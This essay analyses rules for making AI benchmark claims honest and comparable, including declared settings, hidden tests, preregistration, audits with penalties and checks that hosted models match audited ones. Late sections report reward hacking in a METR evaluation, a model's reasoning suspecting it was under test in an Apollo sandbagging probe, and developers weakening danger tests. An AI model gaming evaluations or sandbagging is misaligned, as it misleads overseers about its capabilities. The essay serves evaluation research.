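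A score can be checkable without being comparable, and vice versa. If a company publishes every transcript behind a score from 64 attempts and sets it beside a rival's score from a single attempt, anyone can check the figures, but the comparison is unfair. If it tests both models privately in the same harness, the comparison may be fair, but nobody else can check it.

A false claim can also understate what a model can do. Companies want high scores in mathematics and programming, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, may spare them expensive safeguards or a delayed release.

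### Declared, equal or converted conditions

The simplest rule would create an open class in which companies choose their own budget and harness but must declare every choice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar approach, asking evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness, tokens, attempts, time and cost. It also asks them to state whether the test is meant to find a model's best performance, compare models under shared conditions or test safeguards.

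The playbook cites a UK government test of hacking skills in which performance improved by up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million. Performance was still improving at 100 million, so even the higher score was a lower bound on what the model could do. A reader who didn't know the budget could easily have mistaken that score for the model's maximum.

Declaring settings takes testers almost no extra work, since they have to choose the settings anyway. Declarations let readers see when two scores aren't comparable, but they don't make the scores comparable, and they depend on testers' honesty. Companies that spend heavily to get a high score have the most reason to resist declaring their settings. Reuel and colleagues found that most published results so far omit even basic settings.

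A uniform class gives every model the same harness and budget. This removes two large causes of misleading gaps between scores, and outsiders can repeat the test if the harness is public. But the choice of harness can favour one company. The playbook suggests Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding agents. It is open-source, but OpenAI makes it and presumably trains its own models to work well in it, so Anthropic and Google would have good reason to object. A small set of harnesses chosen in advance, which the playbook also allows, would be fairer. The organiser would then have to pay for several sets of runs and retest older models whenever a harness changes, as METR did when it moved its time-horizon tests to new software.

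Evaluators can also let models run differently and convert their budgets to a common unit, as CCRL does with thinking time. For closed models, the practical unit is money. Where a tester can measure success over repeated attempts, the playbook recommends considering the expected cost of each success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

Suppose model A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a success costs $4 on average. Model B costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds one time in five, so a success costs $2.50 on average. Model B is the better buy, but only if the user can recognise a correct answer and the model has some chance of solving every task. If model B solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, more attempts won't help.

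Conversion shows when a company achieved its score by spending heavily. It doesn't correct for unequal harnesses or for prices set below cost. It takes little extra work because testers already receive the bills. Companies whose models lead on score but not on cost would be its main opponents.

### Hidden tests that change

Equal conditions don't help if one model has already seen the questions. A neutral organiser can keep the questions private, run the test itself and publish the result. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, works this way. Under its published plan (NIST, 2026), outside groups supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST reports each score with a measure of its uncertainty. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started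 with results from only one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but gave no dates for the later phases.

A neutral organiser prevents a company from misreporting its score or training on the questions. The organiser still has to limit how many variants each company may enter, or a company can enter many and pick the luckiest. The developer of a closed model still receives the questions during the test, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the material.

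The organiser could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could look for faulty questions, recalculate old scores and report errors. These corrections would often come after the model in question had left the market. The main burden would be on experts' time, because somebody has to keep writing new questions and run some models on both the old and new sets to make the scores comparable. Developers whose models do best on familiar tests would probably resist, and researchers who need to read the questions to understand why models fail might too.

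### A register of versions and attempts

A company can meet all of these conditions and still mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and the maker of one compares them on 20 benchmarks. By luck alone, its model will lead on about ten. If it publishes only those results, readers will see its model win every comparison.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) points out that system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it tried others. The paper proposes that evaluators register their goals, design and analysis plan before running a test. They may change the plan later if they record and justify the change. The idea comes partly from medicine, where most jurisdictions require drug developers to register their methods before a clinical trial. The paper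 also warns that a factsheet written after the test can make questionable practices look respectable.

For an AI model, the entry in the register would name the snapshot, benchmark, harness, budget, number of runs and counting rule. The company would have to report the results of every registered test, including the ones that went badly. It would also have to label each score with the snapshot's name, so it couldn't advertise one version's score while releasing another version, as Meta did with Llama 4. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's conclusions expire when the company makes an important change to the model or its settings.

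A company that wants to keep its plan private until the launch can publish a hash, a short code computed from the document. Once the plan is released, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document hasn't changed. But a company could register fifty plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, so the register has to count each company's entries and show which ones the company never reported. A hash also can't prove that the company hadn't already run the test in private before registering its plan.

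*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses early testing by using models that didn't exist yet. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the final procedure, with criteria for which future models would count. They used the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, for the main test and five later models for follow-up. Independent evaluators could easily copy this method, but a developer can't use it for its own models because it has each one long before the public does.

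Few evaluators register their test plans. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a registered plan and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. An applicant seeking funding on Manifund for a tamper-evident registration system puts adoption of such checks at "close to zero" (*PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*).

Registration has drawbacks. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for making it compulsory in AI research, but cites a survey in which researchers who recommended the practice also reported more stress and longer projects. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* adds that registering a plan can't guarantee that a test measures the right thing, and that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. This restriction matters mainly to people who are still building a model, because an evaluator testing a finished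 one has much less reason to want that flexibility.

### Inspection and fixed penalties

A register can contain false entries, so someone needs the power to check them. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with confidential access, at four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on querying several versions of a model. Auditors have already run pilots of this kind. At the next level, auditors spend months or longer, interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the audited model. Brundage and colleagues expected this to be feasible by mid-2026. They considered the two highest levels, which are meant to detect deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

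An auditor can catch a large exaggeration by rerunning a random sample of tasks, without rerunning the whole benchmark. If a company reports 80% on a benchmark with thousands of tasks, a sample of 250 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a score inflated by 15 points, but the auditor would probably miss an exaggeration of 2 points.

Inspection also needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. If cheating brings a gain G and inspectors catch it with probability q, the penalty F has to satisfy

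q × F > G

Suppose a false score is worth $1 million in extra sales, and inspectors examine one release in twenty and always find the falsehood. The penalty must exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors find the falsehood only half the time, it must exceed $40 million. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, cheating is unprofitable only when it is worth less than $50,000, even if inspectors always find the falsehood in the releases they examine. Damage to the company's reputation adds to the deterrent, but nobody can set its size in advance.

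The Rybka affair is a good argument for also setting the procedure in advance. Companies should know who may inspect them, what records they have to keep and for how long, which neutral people will decide any case, and where they can appeal.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that only independent evaluation, not better methods, can address a developer's conflict of interest in testing its own model. But an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a conflict too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. This would make an auditor less dependent on any one client, though the money would still come from the industry.

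Several of the audit proposal's listed authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. Like current law, the proposal focuses on safety and security rather than advertised scores. Auditors could rerun a coding test in the same way, but they would need a mandate.

Developers would probably resist inspection more than any other rule. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement the companies' own work. That wording gives companies wide discretion over when to have one.

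### Which rule stops which failure

The table assumes that companies declare their settings honestly, except in the last row.

| Rule | Unequal budget or harness | Training on the test | Best of many attempts | Different version on sale | Undisclosed base model | Weak effort on a danger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open class, everything declared | Reveals it | No | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
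| Uniform class | Stops it | No | Partly | No | No | Can make it worse |
| Converted budgets | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Hidden, renewed tests | Only if the organiser sets both | Mostly stops it | Only with a limit on entries | No | No | No |
| Registered version, all attempts counted | Reveals it | No | Stops it | Reveals it | No | Partly |
| Inspection with fixed penalties | Can find false entries | Can find it | Can find hidden attempts | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |

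Declaration and registration cost little and address most of the failures, but only when companies are honest. Hidden tests and inspections also work when companies are dishonest, but they cost too much to use for every score. A sensible system would therefore require declaration and registration for all advertised scores, and use hidden tests and inspections for a random selection and the highest-stakes claims. A uniform class is worth adding when people want a ranking.

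### A complete record for one score

In this invented example, a company announces that its model, Larch 2, solves 78% of a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. A complete record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What 78% could mean without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison with other models under shared conditions | The most the model can do at any price |
| Model | Snapshot of 1 October, on sale since 8 October | The score of a preview nobody can buy |
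| Base | The company's own | A score that owes much to another company's model |
| Tasks | All 500 tasks in version 3 | 78% of 450 tasks, after the company dropped 50 that the model failed |
| Harness | Public version 2.1, with a code editor and no internet access | A score from a harness that let the model look up solutions |
| Attempts | One per task, averaged over five runs | At least one success in five attempts |
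| Budget | Up to 200,000 output tokens per task, at an average cost of $1.40 | A result that costs $30 per task |
| Error margin | At most 3.6 points either way; single runs from 76.4% to 79.6% | A lead of 2 points that is only luck |
| Versions tried | One on this benchmark, eight others on separate tasks | The best of nine versions |
| Grading | Automatic tests, then a review that removed 15 copied solutions per run | 75% real solutions and 3% copied ones |
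| Prior access | None; the benchmark's owner keeps the tasks private | Answers recalled from training |
| Tester and payment | Independent laboratory, for a fixed fee paid in advance | The company's marking of its own work |
| Registration | Plan published on 25 September, no later changes | A plan chosen after seeing the results |

The field for attempts makes the biggest difference. If 78% is the share of tasks solved at least once in five independent attempts, and every task is equally hard, the chance p of solving a task in one attempt satisfies

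1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.78

This gives p = 0.26. If some tasks are harder than others, the average single-attempt score has to be higher, so 26% is the lowest value consistent with the headline score. A buyer who expects the model to succeed nearly four times out of five might see it succeed only about one time in four.

A missing task count is less harmful. If the company dropped 50 of 500 tasks because the model failed them, a score of 78% on the remaining 450 would mean 351 tasks solved, or 70% of the full set. Choosing the best of nine equally good versions, each tested once, would add about 2 points by luck, given the spread between runs in the record.

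The field for the claim determines how to read the other fields. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, so that readers can judge whether the evaluator's choices suit that purpose and use. A cap of 200,000 tokens is reasonable for comparing two coding models, but it would be a poor choice for measuring how much damage a determined attacker could do with one.

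Evaluators haven't agreed on a standard reporting form. The UK AI Security Institute reported that participants in one discussion did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A short required core with optional additions would probably work best, because a form that covers every possible test would have many irrelevant fields.

### Where chess is a poor guide

Soon after the opening, most chess games reach positions that neither program has stored. CCRL can produce another thousand games by leaving its computers on, while the owner of a benchmark has to pay people to write another thousand questions. Chess opponents also get stronger over time, so the test stays hard. A fixed benchmark eventually becomes so easy that it can't separate the best models, even if nobody has leaked it.

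The chess analogy is weakest on hosting. TCEC runs the engines on its own computer, but developers run closed models on theirs. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that a provider could quietly save money by skipping some of a model's layers, cutting the reasoning budget or returning a stored answer to a similar question. A frozen snapshot in a register is of limited use if nobody can confirm that the company still runs it.

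Cryptography may eventually provide a check. In Song's design, the provider publishes a code that commits it to particular weights, hidden instructions and settings, without revealing them. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment. If a provider has faked a share σ of the work, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If a provider fakes half of the work, the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 0.5^105, which is so small that even an enormous number of attempts to cheat would be unlikely to succeed. If the provider fakes only a tenth of the work, catching it with the same certainty takes 691 checks. Song's default setting uses 105 checks in each of three groups, so a provider could fake just under half of the work and still pass.

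The method is still far from practical for leading models. Song's prototype took about 450 seconds of graphics-card time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, although checking it took only about a hundredth of a second. Chips that can verify which software they are running are much faster, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes, but customers then have to trust the hardware. Until one of these methods works at full scale, evaluators have to rely on repeated tests, statistical signatures and inspections.

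Chess also has one task. A language model writes programs, answers medical questions and translates letters, and no result on one of these settles which model is better overall. Suppose model A scores 80% in programming and 60% in chemistry, while model B scores 70% and 75%. If programming has weight w in the combined score, A leads only when

80w + 60(1 − w) > 70w + 75(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 0.6. A tester can therefore change the winner without changing a single result. Organisers who publish a combined ranking should fix the weights before they see the scores, and always show the separate results. A buyer with one job in mind should ignore the combined ranking and look at the relevant test.

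### When a developer prefers a low score

Chess programmers almost never gained from making their programs look weak, so chess rules mainly guard against unfair help. Tests of dangerous abilities also need rules against testers making too little effort. A company that wants a reassuring result can use a small budget, a poor harness or a version of the model that refuses most questions. Even if the company disclosed these choices, a careless reader could still get the wrong impression.

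A fair rule for such tests would require the strongest harness available and a budget that keeps rising until the score levels off. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the report should call the score a lower bound, as OpenAI's playbook recommends. The average attempt matters most for an everyday product, but when an attacker can retry a dangerous task and recognise success, the tester should count the task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. The report should also state how many questions the model refused, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

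Removing suspicious successes can push the score in the direction the developer wants. The playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut without doing the task properly. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower figure is the better measure of ability, but a company could misuse such reviews to explain away alarming results. Publishing both figures, with the reason for each exclusion, would let outsiders judge whether the exclusions were justified.

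A model may also hold back without being told to, which evaluators call sandbagging. According to the playbook, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control samples. The good scores are reassuring, but the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

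Developers also need to fix thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a company can set the threshold just above whatever its model scores. For full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers must report whether they registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change their conclusion.

To refute a claim that a model can't do something, outsiders need only find a method that gets the same snapshot to do it reliably. The law could give approved laboratories access to the snapshot for this purpose and penalise a company that had skipped obvious ways of improving its result.

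### Objections from developers

Developers have legitimate trade secrets, and some test details could help people build weapons. But most of the Larch 2 record isn't secret. A company can reveal how many attempts it made and what they cost without revealing how it trained the model. For the sensitive parts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do with private accounts. The public would have to trust the auditors' summary, which is weaker than checking the evidence but better than relying on the company alone.

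The cost to small developers is a stronger objection to inspections than to disclosure. At $1.40 per task, five runs of the 500 tasks in the example cost $3,500, which most companies that train models can afford. An audit lasting months would be harder to afford. Lawmakers could limit compulsory audits to the largest developers, as California does with its stricter reporting duties, and let small companies enter hidden tests for free. A small company with a very dangerous model should still have to be tested.

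Companies also worry that checks will delay releases. Checks on ordinary scores needn't, because a company could release its model on the planned day and label the score "company-reported" until an outsider confirms it. For dangerous abilities, a result that arrives after the release may be too late, so some delay is necessary. Registering the test plan while the model is still in training would shorten that delay.

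The most persuasive objection is that uniform conditions penalise new designs. It applies particularly to rankings. The remedy is to publish two scores, as ARC Prize does, much like the ICGA's two titles. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft moves further from uniform conditions, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital choosing a model for its own records will learn more from a test it designed itself than from a general benchmark. But if two hospitals each design their own test, a third hospital can't use their scores to determine which model is better.
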